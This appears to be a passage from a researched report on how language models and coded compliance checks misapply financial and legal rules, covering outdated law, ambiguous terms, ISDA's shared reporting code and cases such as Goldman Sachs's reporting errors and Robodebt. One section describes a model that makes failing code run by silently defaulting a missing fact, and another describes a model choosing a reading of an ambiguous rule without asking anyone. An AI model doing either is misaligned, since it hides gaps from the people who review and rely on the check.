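Guo and colleagues also examined the gaps that their system missed in the test data. In 35% of them, the text implied an obligation without using a word such as "shall" or "must". For example, if an exchange requires a company to publish a shareholder's selling plan within a day of receiving it, the shareholder must send the plan to the company early enough, although no sentence explicitly requires this. Another 29% depended on chains of three or more references, and 21% existed only under one country's version of the rule. The sample was small, at 17 full gaps, with another 23 partial gaps included in one part of the paper.

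The system's trial at a bank produced a similar pattern. Staff found 47 gaps that the system had missed, including 23 in chains of Basel III amendments and 14 in implicit MiFID II obligations. That count excludes any gaps that staff also missed.

### Out-of-date law

A check can also translate a rule correctly but apply it to a date when the rule was not in force. Suppose the exchange extends the notice period from 15 to 20 days on 1 July. Code that still uses 15 days will pass an August sale made after 16 days' notice, even though the sale breaches the new rule. Updating the number to 20 can make the code flag a May sale that was lawful at the time, which matters when auditors test last year's sales.

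Models make the first mistake when they rely on what they learned in training. For *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 115 questions about German provisions that changed after November 2024, including some in tax and commercial law. The table shows how often each model reached the right outcome.

| What the model could use | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
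| Its training only | 40% | 24% |
| Web search | 47% | 63% |
| Statutes filtered by date | 83% | 83–87% |

Even the 40% overstates how well GPT-5.1 did, because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer and its reasoning without outside sources was never fully correct. It also never declined to answer, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times. Filtering by date corrected most of the wrong outcomes, but only about half of the answers then had fully correct reasoning.

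The opposite mistake is to apply new law to old events. In one example from Prior and colleagues, an auditor negligently approves a company's accounts in March 2020 and causes a loss of €1.2 million. The law at the time capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, but the current cap for such a company is €1.5 million. A model that uses the current text awards the full €1.2 million. On single-provision questions of this kind, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 35% of the time on its own and about 80% with statutes filtered by date.

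This preference for new law can be very strong. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on Chinese civil cases from around the introduction of the 2021 Civil Code. Each model had to name the provisions the judges had applied, including the correct version of each. All nine scored above 70% when the new code governed and below 25% when an older statute did. Yet the same models could identify which version a given provision came from at least 88% of the time, so they were failing to apply a distinction they could usually make. A hint about how laws apply over time raised GPT-5.4's score on the old-law cases from 24% to 42% at high reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 13% or below with the same hint.

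Sometimes the old rule continues to apply for a while after a new one takes effect. In the Korean company-size rules that Bae coded, one such transitional clause is in an addendum rather than the main text. The official database prints old addenda at the foot of the current decree even after they have expired, so a tool can miss a clause that still applies or apply one that has expired. For the years when the clause was in force, adding it and a limit on repeat grace periods raised the code's agreement with companies' disclosures from 83–86% to 89–90%. Using the wrong year's size limits mattered less. Applying the 2025 limits to 2015–2023 changed only 3.5% of the size decisions. In US income tax, by contrast, applying the previous year's law changed the tax by 1% or more on half of the returns that Bae tested.

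One remedy is to keep a complete set of dated legal texts, which someone has to build. Legislatures often publish an amendment as a list of edits to the old text, and models are unreliable at merging them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a result in which models produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. This test is strict, since a harmless difference in wording counts as a failure. Some changes also come without any instruction to edit the old text. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) includes cases where a later act implicitly replaces an earlier one, often by setting new thresholds or tax brackets, and cases where a published correction alters a definition.

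Even a well-maintained collection lags slightly behind new rules. Guo and colleagues' system updates its map of provisions every night, and they report a delay of up to 18 hours after a new rule appears. (They also give 18 hours as the median delay, so the maximum may be longer.) During the delay the system searches without the map, and switching the map off in their tests reduced the F1 for detecting gaps by 4.6 points. The delay hardly matters for most rules, because firms usually have more than 30 days to comply, but it could matter for an emergency order from a regulator.

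Supplying the new text does not guarantee that a model will use it. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) asked five older open-weight models whether documents complied with a rule, then changed the rule and asked again. Deleting the rule altered 5% of the verdicts, and replacing "must" with "must not" altered 7%. Four of the models were 90–92% accurate with the original rules, mainly because most cases were easy enough to decide without them. When a case depended on the rule, the models followed it much more closely. Still, a firm that uses a model to judge cases directly could update the text and see almost no change in its results, whether or not the amendment should have changed them. If the check were coded instead, someone could at least search the code for the number 15.

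### Which errors have shrunk

None of the 2026 tests repeats Li and colleagues' breakdown with a current model. The best substitutes are tests on tax, which has many thresholds, exceptions and dates.

Calculation errors have become less common. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), models made calculation errors on most of the US tax returns they attempted. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, invented line numbers on a form for a health-insurance credit. By September 2026, calculation was the easiest category for nearly every model in Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, a set of 193 questions mostly about corporate tax. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88% on it.

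Finding the right rule remains harder. In the same test, no model scored above 74% on preparing forms and filings or on disputes and procedure, which includes deciding which rules and rulings apply. *FinRule-Bench* (2026) found a similar difference in accounting with older models. They were fairly accurate at checking a financial statement against one principle, but much worse at working out which of many principles it violated.

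Models also still leave out required elements. Claude Fable 5.1 earned 78% of the available credit, but only 49% of its answers met every requirement the experts had set, and no model did better. Vals AI concludes that a typical answer earns most of the points but omits at least one required element. In a compliance check, that element might be the exception for court-enforced sales.

Models have improved at handling exceptions to exceptions, at least on the invented spacecraft law that Simpson and colleagues used. Claude Opus 4.6 gave seven wrong answers in March 2026 and about one in April. One of the March errors involved a 59-year-old pilot without a licence. The law exempted anyone with 1,000 flight hours, whatever their age, but the model seems to have tied this exemption to another one for people over 60. When the researchers told it to consider each exemption independently, wrongful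 rejections fell to four, but it wrongly approved 20 other applicants.

There is less evidence on guessing missing facts. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University with 55 invented tax returns for 2025, withholds some facts so that the model has to notice the gap and ask a simulated taxpayer. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final result on 82% of the returns. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on a stricter measure, getting every key field right on 64%. The published results do not show how many of the errors came from guessing, but they do show that the stronger models' errors cluster. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was wrong about medical and dental deductions at 5.2 times its average error rate. A good overall score can therefore hide a rule that the model often gets wrong.

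### Errors that crash and errors that look right

For a reviewer, the effect of a mistake matters more than the step where it arose. Some mistakes stop the program or produce an obviously odd result, such as an alert on every sale in the year, while others produce a wrong result that looks plausible.

*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives examples of both, from a January 2024 model. In a warm-up exercise, the model called a function that did not exist, so the code failed at once. It then translated four statements of rules, and three of the translations ran and looked right but were wrong. One of them measured distance with a function that ignores height, so a satellite 400 kilometres overhead would count as zero metres away. Newer models will make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones may be no easier to spot.

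Automatic repair mostly removes mistakes that trigger an error message. In five runs that *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) reports, a model turned a sentence of policy into a coded rule. Two drafts contained the same syntax error, and the model fixed both after one error message. Models were much worse at spotting a rule that could never take effect because of the rules around it. They found this fault in only two or three of ten sets of 64 rules, while conventional software that analyses the structure of rules found it every time. However, such software cannot detect that the code leaves out an exception contained in the law.

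Repair can also turn a visible mistake into a hidden one. Suppose the company's records have no field for court orders. The first of these two lines stops the program with an error:

```python
if sale["judicial_enforcement"]:
if sale.get("judicial_enforcement", False):
```

The second line treats every sale as ordinary and lets the program continue. A model given the error message and told to make the code run could easily make that change. The firm would have learned from the crash that it lacked a fact the rule depends on. After the change, the check runs on every sale but never tests for a court order.

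The other mistakes in the share-sale check are just as hard to notice. Code that counts calendar days instead of trading days gives a wrong answer only when the sale is at least 15 calendar days but fewer than 15 trading days after the announcement, so a reviewer could read hundreds of correct results without seeing an error. To find the mistake, someone has to test a date in that range and already know the right answer.

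## What happens when a rule has more than one reasonable reading

Sometimes two competent lawyers read the same provision differently and neither is clearly wrong. Suppose an exchange requires a listed company to publish a shareholder's selling plan "promptly" after receiving it. One lawyer advises publishing the same day, while another thinks the next trading day is soon enough. Whoever codes the compliance check has to choose one cut-off, and the people who use the check may never learn that the lawyers disagreed.

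### Why rules use open terms

Legal theorists distinguish fixed rules from standards. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, illustrate the difference with a speed limit of 45 miles per hour and a shop's duty to take reasonable care over a spill on its floor. Anyone can apply the speed limit by reading a number, but the shop's duty takes judgment about the circumstances. The 15-day notice period is a fixed rule, while "promptly", "fair" and "reasonable steps" are open terms that take the same kind of judgment as the shop's duty.

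Regulators have good reasons to use open terms. A company that receives a complete plan at nine in the morning can publish it within the hour, but a company that receives one with a missing page on the eve of a holiday cannot. Any fixed deadline would be too lenient for the first company or too strict for the second. With a fixed deadline, every firm also knows how long it may wait. Sometimes open wording is all the drafters could agree on. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) points out that diplomats deliberately write open clauses so that states with different interests can sign.

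Gur-Arieh and colleagues also separate ambiguity from vagueness. An ambiguous word has several distinct meanings; for example, "days" can mean calendar days or trading days. A vague word, such as "promptly", has one meaning, but it is unclear exactly what that meaning covers. A definition can settle which kind of day counts, but even a careful definition of "promptly" will leave some borderline cases.

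In this invented example, the company receives the plan at 10:00 on a Friday and the market closes at 15:00. Each column is based on a different cut-off.

| Company publishes | Before the close that day | Within 24 hours | By the end of the next trading day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 14:00 | compliant | compliant | compliant |
| Saturday 09:00 | breach | compliant | compliant |
| Monday 14:00 | breach | breach | compliant |
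| Tuesday 10:00 | breach | breach | breach |

A lawyer can write that Monday is probably acceptable if the company had a good reason for the delay, but code that returns only "compliant" or "breach" can't give that answer. The programmer could add a third result, "refer to an officer", for the Saturday and Monday cases. That would help, but someone would still have to decide where the doubtful range starts and ends.

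None of the three cut-offs is an interpretation error as long as the law supports it. If the exchange or a court later rules one out, that cut-off becomes an error, and the check may already have passed a year of late announcements as compliant.

Some duties have no natural cut-off. Under the suitability rules for investment advice, an adviser has to consider the client's knowledge, finances and objectives together. A firm might code this as a ban on selling products with a risk score above 4 to clients who scored below 4 on a questionnaire. If a client scored 5 but needs the money for a house in ten months, the check would allow the sale of a high-risk product, which many advisers would call unsuitable. The check is useful for catching the worst mismatches, but "compliant" here only means that the sale was within the firm's own scoring limits. A check on the 15-day period, by contrast, tests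 the same fact that the regulation names.

### How models choose between readings

If a firm lets a language model choose between readings of a rule, the model may not choose the same one each time. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They had a model summarize each case in three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. Then they asked each of three models 20 times which party should win, using identical text and with the temperature setting, which controls randomness, at zero. They called a model unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest.

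| Model | Unstable questions | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

They also tried o1, an early reasoning model whose temperature they couldn't lower, on 50 of the questions. It was unstable on 28% of them.

A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in any of them. The contradictions came from weighing the arguments differently. In one case the outcome depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary", and the models' answers to that question varied between runs. So a reviewer who saw only one of the answers would find nothing wrong with it.

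These percentages are higher than the chance of getting a different answer on a second try, because one odd answer in 20 is enough to count as instability. In *Pinned and Still Unstable (2026)*, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of chatbot answers, ten times per pair. Its verdicts were not unanimous on 20% of the pairs, but two runs picked at random disagreed only 6.4% of the time.

The closest tests of 2026 models also used non-legal material. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on judgments such as whether a text was toxic. The researchers chose items on which models were likely to be unsure. Then they repeated the question, added a meaningless string of characters to the prompt, or swapped the order of two arguments. On average, 2% to 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. Newer models are probably steadier on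 legal questions too, but these results do not show by how much, and split appeals are unusually hard.

Even slight inconsistency in how a model interprets a rule matters when the tool writes code, because the model interprets a word like "promptly" only once, while writing the check. The check's results don't show that a second attempt might have produced a different cut-off.

A firm can find some of these choices by having the tool write the check several times, preferably with different models, and comparing the results on the same cases. *Jagged Judges* supports this approach. Of the predictors that needed little compute, disagreement within a panel of models best predicted which verdicts would change. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a similar design for content moderation, in which a model judges a post under several paraphrases of one policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends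 the case to the people who write the policy.

Rewording a question can change a model's answer more than repeating it does. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes and asked in nine ways whether the policy covered the loss. GPT-4, the strongest of the models, gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only 5 disputes, and to at least eight in about half. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether you disagree that somebody is not covered.

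The researchers also had answers from over 1,300 people. In one dispute, a policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source, and a sculptor's bathtub full of paint cracked and leaked. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people agreed. Across all the disputes, GPT-4's answers matched the majority view 83% of the time, after the researchers had chosen the most favourable way to read its probabilities. Always answering "covered" would have matched it 61% of the time.

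Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider tested GPT-5 in a 2026 follow-up. According to Purushothama and colleagues, the model was fairly robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, but its answers still matched human judgment poorly.

Other recent results are mixed. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* tested three frontier models on legal questions rewritten in everyday language and in distressed language, and the effects ranged from almost none to significant. In *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026), 19 models got less than 70% of constitutional reasoning tasks right and were heavily influenced by logically irrelevant features. Some of those models, including GPT-4o, were already old.

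### Why a stable answer can still be wrong

GPT-5's results suggest that rewording is becoming less of a problem, but a model can still give the same wrong answer every time. A model that said "covered" in all 138 insurance disputes, however the question was worded, would be perfectly stable but would disagree with the human majority in 54 of them.

Agreement between models is also weak evidence, because a second model's reading is not independent of the first's. The models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study agreed with each other on 70% to 79% of the questions, far more often than they agreed with the courts. Similar training may explain this, or the summaries may have favoured one side.

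Patel and colleagues studied how models turn an open term into a number. They asked 26 models and 500 people about 25 quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of the people said what amount would be reasonable, and the rest said what would be ideal. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human answers. The typical model and human answers were close for some questions, such as how many days a business may take to accept a contract.

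The spread of answers, however, differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models' answers clustered more tightly. Nearly all the models gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice, possibly because some landlord laws use that figure. A firm that ran its tool ten times on a question like this would get ten identical answers, so comparing them would not reveal that the term had more than one reasonable reading.

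The models may also lean towards companies. When asked what share of its profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features, the models gave a median answer of 5%, while people gave 15%. The models allowed employers to keep former staff from joining competitors for 12 months, while people allowed 6. The researchers call these patterns suggestive, and they gave the models no context and told them not to explain their answers. Still, a compliance department should be wary of a tool whose default readings suit the firm.

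Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, are much more optimistic. They hid a term in real contracts, described a situation in which it would matter, and asked people and models to predict what the parties had agreed. Lay people were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and models 88%. The models' predictions changed when the researchers rewrote other parts of the contract, so the models were not just repeating standard terms.

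This is good evidence that models can infer a lot from the rest of a document. But they were nearly perfect only when the hidden term was commercially normal, and were right about 60% of the time when it was unusual. Each contract also had a correct answer, because the researchers hid a term the parties had already written. When a regulator leaves out a number on purpose, there is no hidden number to recover. Arbel and Hoffman limit their argument to gaps that the parties did not leave deliberately.

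The right reading of a rule also depends on whose understanding of its words counts. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that models followed lay intuitions more closely than legal doctrine. That may suit a judge who wants to know what ordinary people mean by a word. But in financial regulation, guidance and past penalties may have given "reasonable steps" a narrower meaning, which a model that relies on ordinary usage can miss.

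Models can be more useful when asked for a range of views. Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o play the 2,835 participants in a 2020 survey about what counts as a "vehicle", giving it realistic demographic profiles. The spread of its answers did not differ significantly from that of the real participants. A compliance team could use this method to find terms that people interpret differently, but it would still need a lawyer to say which reading the supervisor is likely to adopt.

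### When one answer hides a dispute

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a problem they call ambiguity collapse, in which a term has several legitimate readings and a model settles on one, bypassing the debate people would normally have about it. Their main legal example is an American insurance case that depended on whether installing a trampoline in the ground counts as "landscaping". A judge asked a chatbot, which said yes and explained why. But the answer depends on whether the word means improving how land looks, maintaining plants or changing the ground for some other purpose. A judge who chooses between these meanings has to give public reasons that others can challenge on appeal, whereas the chatbot presented its choice as a fact about English.

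On this view, better models would not solve the problem, and agreement among models could make it worse, because people would no longer notice that the meaning was open to dispute. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick one meaning to be useful, and that this does harm only in some cases. Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't establish how often the harm occurs.

One could object that hand-written code also commits to a single reading, since a programmer who types "24 hours" into a conventional program removes the ambiguity just as thoroughly. One of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' own examples supports this objection. The US tax authority's Interactive Tax Assistant uses fixed question trees and asks taxpayers to answer yes or no to questions such as whether an expense was "necessary". Some may learn only later that courts disagree about the answer.

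The reply is correct as far as it goes, so it makes more sense to judge the process than the kind of software. The process should record which reading the code applies, which alternatives people considered and who approved the choice. For the "promptly" check, the record could be very short:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reading in the code | By the end of the next trading day |
| Alternatives | Before the close on the day of receipt; within 24 hours |
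| Reason | Staff need time to confirm the plan with the shareholder |
| Approved by | Outside securities counsel, 12 January 2026 |
| Reopen if | The exchange issues guidance or penalises a next-day announcement |

Plenty of hand-written code would fail this test. A programmer may have entered the number years ago, left no note and since changed jobs. Li and colleagues' FinCheck would pass only in part, because its code comments refer to the rule but do not record its other possible readings or whether a lawyer agreed with the one chosen.

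Using a language model makes it easier to leave no record of how an ambiguous term was interpreted. A programmer who is unsure what "promptly" means will usually email the compliance officer, whereas a model can fill in a number without asking. A firm can instruct the tool to list every ambiguous term, propose at least two readings of each and wait for a named person to choose. The list may still be incomplete, so the lawyer should read the provision before looking at the list.

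A good record of the chosen reading helps the firm find every check that needs changing when guidance appears. It also gives an inspector more than a number to examine, though it does not make the reading correct.

### Settling the reading outside the tool

When a rule has more than one reasonable reading, a firm usually starts by getting a legal opinion, in which a lawyer states how a court or supervisor would probably interpret the rule in the firm's situation. The opinion is evidence that the firm took care, but it does not bind the supervisor.

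The regulator's own view carries more weight. The regulator may publish guidance for all firms, although guidance on an open term often consists of examples and more open terms. In the United States, a firm can also ask an agency's staff for a no-action letter, in which the staff say they will not recommend enforcement action if the firm does what it has described. Such a letter normally covers only those facts, and the staff can withdraw it, so a programmer who codes it as a general exemption introduces a new error.

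Regulators could also publish the code themselves. Finadium's *ISDA provides overview of regulatory reporting via machine-executable code* describes this as one form of digital regulatory reporting, in which firms' systems would read and run the official rules directly. Policy-makers have launched several such projects with market participants, according to ISDA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting* (2022). Official code would remove much of the doubt about what the regulator wants, but it would need a legal status so firms know whether to follow the text or the code when the two conflict. A regulator that codes "promptly" as 24 hours would also lose the flexibility that the word was meant to provide.

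### ISDA's shared reading of the reporting rules

The other form of digital reporting relies on firms agreeing among themselves. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, and firms must report their derivatives trades to regulators in great detail. The trade body for derivatives, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA, 2023), warned in a fact sheet that firms may interpret the same reporting requirements differently, which leads to errors, inconsistent data and possible penalties.

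Its answer, also called Digital Regulatory Reporting or DRR, works roughly like this:

1. A committee of industry participants reviews a set of reporting rules and agrees on one interpretation.
2. Developers turn that interpretation into code using the Common Domain Model, a free standard for describing financial products, trades and what happens to them over time.
3. ISDA publishes the code in a form that both people and machines can read.
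4. Each firm converts its own trade data into the standard format and runs the code, or compares the code with its own system.

The first version, in 2022, covered amended rules of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). ISDA's *A Digital Approach to Reporting* (2022) presents the comparison in step 4 as new because it let firms check whether they read the rules the same way as their peers. A firm that finds a difference has to explain or correct it, which can be valuable even if the firm never runs the shared code.

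Much of the work carries over between countries. ISDA estimated that the European version could directly reuse about 70% of the coded CFTC rules, as The Full FX's *ISDA Opens Digital Regulatory Reporting to All* reported. By March 2026 the code covered eight sets of reporting rules worldwide, according to Markets Media's *LSEG TradeAgent Integrates ISDA DRR* (2026).

ISDA's process documents the interpretation and its approval much better than a lone programmer does, because anyone can read the interpretation in the code and a known group approved it. ISDA's public descriptions give less detail about rejected alternatives. Sometimes an ISDA group leaves a choice open. In 2022 the CFTC began to require firms to report whether a counterparty was a federal entity. ISDA's *CFTC Requirement* (2022) explains that a separate ISDA working group drew up two standard wordings for asking counterparties,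 and each firm could use either.

In April, ISDA (2026) said it was developing AI agents to convert rule changes into code and to explain when and why people made particular coding choices. These explanations could make the record easier to search. But if nobody wrote down why the committee rejected a reading, an agent may give a plausible reason that no one on the committee had.

Agreeing on an interpretation with other firms protects a firm from being the only one with an odd reading. A group of specialists is also more likely than one specialist to notice a forgotten exception, and a supervisor will probably be more lenient with a firm that followed a careful industry standard than with one that relied on its own guess. Most of these descriptions come from ISDA promoting its own product, but the benefits are plausible.

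The protection is limited because an industry committee cannot decide what the law means, and a regulator can reject its interpretation. The participants also share an interest in readings that are cheap to follow, so their agreement is weaker evidence when the agreed reading is the cheapest one. Their agreement would carry more weight if the regulator had reviewed the reading.

The shared code doesn't control what data firms put into it either. ISDA (2025) found in interviews that firms connect to the code at different points. Some use the standard format throughout their trading systems, some introduce it after the trade, and some convert the data only when they report. Even if every firm agrees what "execution time" means, one might supply the time its back office booked the trade, and the code would then produce a well-formed report with the wrong time.

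Reporting rules also suit this method unusually well. They mostly specify which facts go into which field, so a committee can settle a question once for millions of trades. Other duties require judgment about a particular client, such as whether an investment suits someone who needs the money in ten months. An industry can agree on which facts an adviser should collect and which cases need a closer look, but it can't agree on the answer in advance, so a person still has to judge each case.

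Finally, agreement makes a mistake harder to notice. When firms interpret a rule separately, a regulator can spot one firm's error because its reports differ from the others'. If the committee has misread the rule, every firm that runs the shared code will file reports with the same error.

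## How one wrong reading spreads through a firm and across firms

An analyst who misreads a rule gets some of their own cases wrong, but if the misreading is in the code of a compliance check, the firm gets every affected case wrong until someone changes the code. An error in code shared across an industry reaches many firms at once.

### The same mistake 200 times a day

Suppose a bank checks 10,000 payments a day and does not have to report those under €1,000 unless they are in cash. The code leaves out the exception for cash, so it exempts every payment under €1,000. If 2% of the payments are cash payments under €1,000, the check misses 200 payments a day that the bank should report.

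| Time before someone notices | Missed violations |
|---|---|
| One day | 200 |
| One month (21 working days) | 4,200 |
| One year (250 working days) | 50,000 |
| Seven years | 350,000 |

Now suppose analysts decide each case by hand and make careless slips on 2% of them. The bank still gets 200 wrong results a day, but some are unnecessary reports and others are missing reports. If a second analyst independently repeats the work, the two will disagree about 392 payments and will both be wrong about only 4. Running the code a second time produces the same 200 wrong results and no disagreements.

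Real analysts are less independent than this because they share training and manuals, and a wrong sentence in a manual can mislead a whole team. But an analyst who handles a cash payment may remember the exception or ask a colleague about it, while the code treats every small cash payment the same way.

That consistency can make the check look reliable. The error was there from the first day, so the number of reports never drops suddenly. All 200 mistakes also lead to fewer reports and less work, so staff have little reason to complain.

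A random sample of 100 payments has an 87% chance of including at least one that the tool got wrong. But a reviewer who checks the sample against the tool's own summary of the rule, which also omits the exception, will approve the whole sample.

A misreading can also spread from one check to others. If a tool misreads the definition of "controlling shareholder" and stores that reading, every check that uses it will have the same error.

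Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a related problem, interpretive lock-in, in which an early reading becomes the default because later work depends on it. In one of their examples, later researchers treat a dataset labelled by a language model as the truth. A bank could make the same mistake by testing a new version of its tool against its old results. If the new version handled cash payments correctly, it would disagree with the old results on 2% of cases, and the bank might count those disagreements as errors.

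### Nine years of wrong trade reports

Failures of conventional software show how long such errors can last. Investment firms in the UK must send details of their trades to the FCA, which uses them to look for insider dealing and market manipulation. In 2019 the FCA fined UBS and Goldman Sachs International for errors dating back to November 2007, when new European reporting rules took effect. The figures in this table come from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2019) on Goldman Sachs, the FCA's announcement about UBS and a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

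| | UBS | Goldman Sachs International |
|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2007 to May 2017 | November 2007 to March 2017 |
| Reports with wrong details | about 83 million | 204.1 million |
| Missing reports | 3.65 million | 9.5 million |
| Reports the firm should not have sent | 49.1 million | 6.6 million |
| Total | 135.8 million | 220.2 million |
| Fine | £27.6 million | £34.3 million |

Goldman Sachs's total equals about 15% of all the reports it sent in the period. Just eleven mistakes, each repeated at least a million times, account for 97% of it. These are the six largest:

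| What the firm's systems did | Period | Reports | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a clearing house's owner as the counterparty instead of the clearing house | Nov 2007 – Apr 2011 | 72.7 million | Unclear |
| Reported that the firm had acted as an agent when it had traded as principal | Nov 2007 – May 2010 | 51.4 million | Interpretation |
| Used an internal code for counterparties that had an official one | Nov 2007 – Dec 2014 | 50.4 million | Data |
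| Merged or rearranged separate derivatives trades | Nov 2007 – Mar 2017 | 17.2 million | Interpretation |
| Left out shares that were missing from an official EU list | Jun 2013 – Jul 2015 | 8.8 million | Data |
| Used an internal code without looking for a second type of official code | Jun 2011 – Mar 2013 | 4.4 million | Coding |

The last column is an inference from the FCA's descriptions, since the FCA does not classify the errors this way. A data fault means the system applied the right rule to wrong or missing facts, while an interpretation fault means it applied the wrong rule to the right facts. The clearing-house error could be either. Someone may have thought that the owner counted as the counterparty, or a table may have contained the wrong code. Because that error was the largest, we can't tell from the notice whether bad data or bad interpretation caused more of the wrong reports.

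The merged trades are the closest match to a language model that chooses a reading without asking anyone. The system reported several trades as one when they had the same price, product and date and took place in the same second. According to the FCA, nobody appears to have discussed with Compliance or the reporting team whether this logic met the rules. The firm found the problem in early 2016, more than eight years after it began, when it improved its checks of reports against other records.

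Goldman Sachs had been checking samples of its reports all along. In 2009 its internal auditors found that these controls tested whether the reports were accurate but did too little to detect missing ones. Later, the firm independently rebuilt its full list of trades and compared it with the reports it had sent, which exposed errors that its more detailed controls had missed. An outside expert, appointed by the firm at the FCA's demand, recommended that it document its interpretation of the reporting rules in more detail.

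The FCA blamed UBS's reporting errors on weaknesses in managing changes, maintaining reference data and testing reports. The 83 million inaccurate reports had incorrect counterparty codes, which suggests a data fault. The 49.1 million unnecessary reports could have come from a misreading of which trades the rules cover, but the FCA did not say in its announcement whether they did.

The totals are large partly because big banks report so many trades. A check on sales by controlling shareholders would never produce millions of errors, though it could stay wrong for just as long. The FCA found that Goldman Sachs's errors were not deliberate and caused no losses to consumers, although they could have hindered the regulator's search for market abuse.

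### Robodebt, an unlawful reading applied to 433,000 people

Errors can do much more harm when software uses a misreading of a rule to make demands on people. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme, tried to recover welfare payments that people had supposedly received by under-reporting their income. Officials chose the reading, and the software applied it. The case is evidence, from outside finance, of what happens after someone automates a misreading, but not of how often language models misread rules.

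Recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office had figures for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme compared them:

1. It took a person's annual employment income from tax records.
2. It divided that income equally among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
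4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If they failed to do so, the agency demanded repayment.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost their job and then claimed benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Their average income over the full year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would count A$1,000 of unreported income in each of those 13 fortnights.

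In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging had produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

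Unlike Goldman Sachs's merged trades, this misreading was noticed. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal that ministers approved in 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. After heavy public criticism, the government paused the scheme in January 2017. Three months later the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. It continued until late 2019, when the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior law officer, advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

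The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. An outside review can therefore make a bad reading harder to challenge if the reviewers rely on the people who run the system for information. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's bank supervisor, quotes the inquiry's criticism of four oversight bodies, including the Ombudsman's office and the appeals tribunal, for not impeding the scheme.

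Correcting individual cases was not enough either, because the system went on averaging other people's income even when someone used old payslips to challenge their own debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the welfare agency identify tribunal cases with significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended opening the business rules behind automated decisions to independent experts. A bank could apply the first recommendation by requiring an officer who overturns a result to report any fault in the rule behind it.

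### Why the lack of public incidents is weak evidence

A limited search up to late 2026 found no public case in which a language model's misreading of a rule caused a compliance failure at a financial firm. This is only slightly reassuring, because even if such misreadings were common, few cases would probably be public yet.

Compliance failures can go undetected for many years. Federal regulators fined American Express US$350 million for allegedly failing, over roughly a decade, to detect and report US$13 billion in potentially illicit activity, according to Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses*. Nothing indicates that AI was involved, but that period is longer than most firms have used language models.

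Firms also don't always report the errors they find. According to a law firm's summary, CMS's *FCA: Final Notice: Infinox Capital Limited*, the broker Infinox learned from an outside review that it had failed to submit 46,053 trade reports. It did not tell the FCA, which found the gap itself and fined the firm £99,200. Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, described a Wolters Kluwer study that found most banks unprepared to stop or report a malfunctioning AI model. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products, so it benefits when banks worry about such failures.

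Even a published penalty might not show that a language model was responsible. The long notice on Goldman Sachs leaves the cause of the firm's largest error unclear. A future notice could attribute an error to poor testing without mentioning that a model wrote the code.

A less worrying possibility is that reviewers are catching the errors, or that firms may not yet rely on the tools enough for an error to matter. Bhavi Mehta, a partner at the consultancy Bain, told Insurance Journal that AI was still experimental at most financial firms and that they had introduced it only in very narrow areas. If so, the present record is weak evidence of what will happen once firms use these tools for most of their checks.

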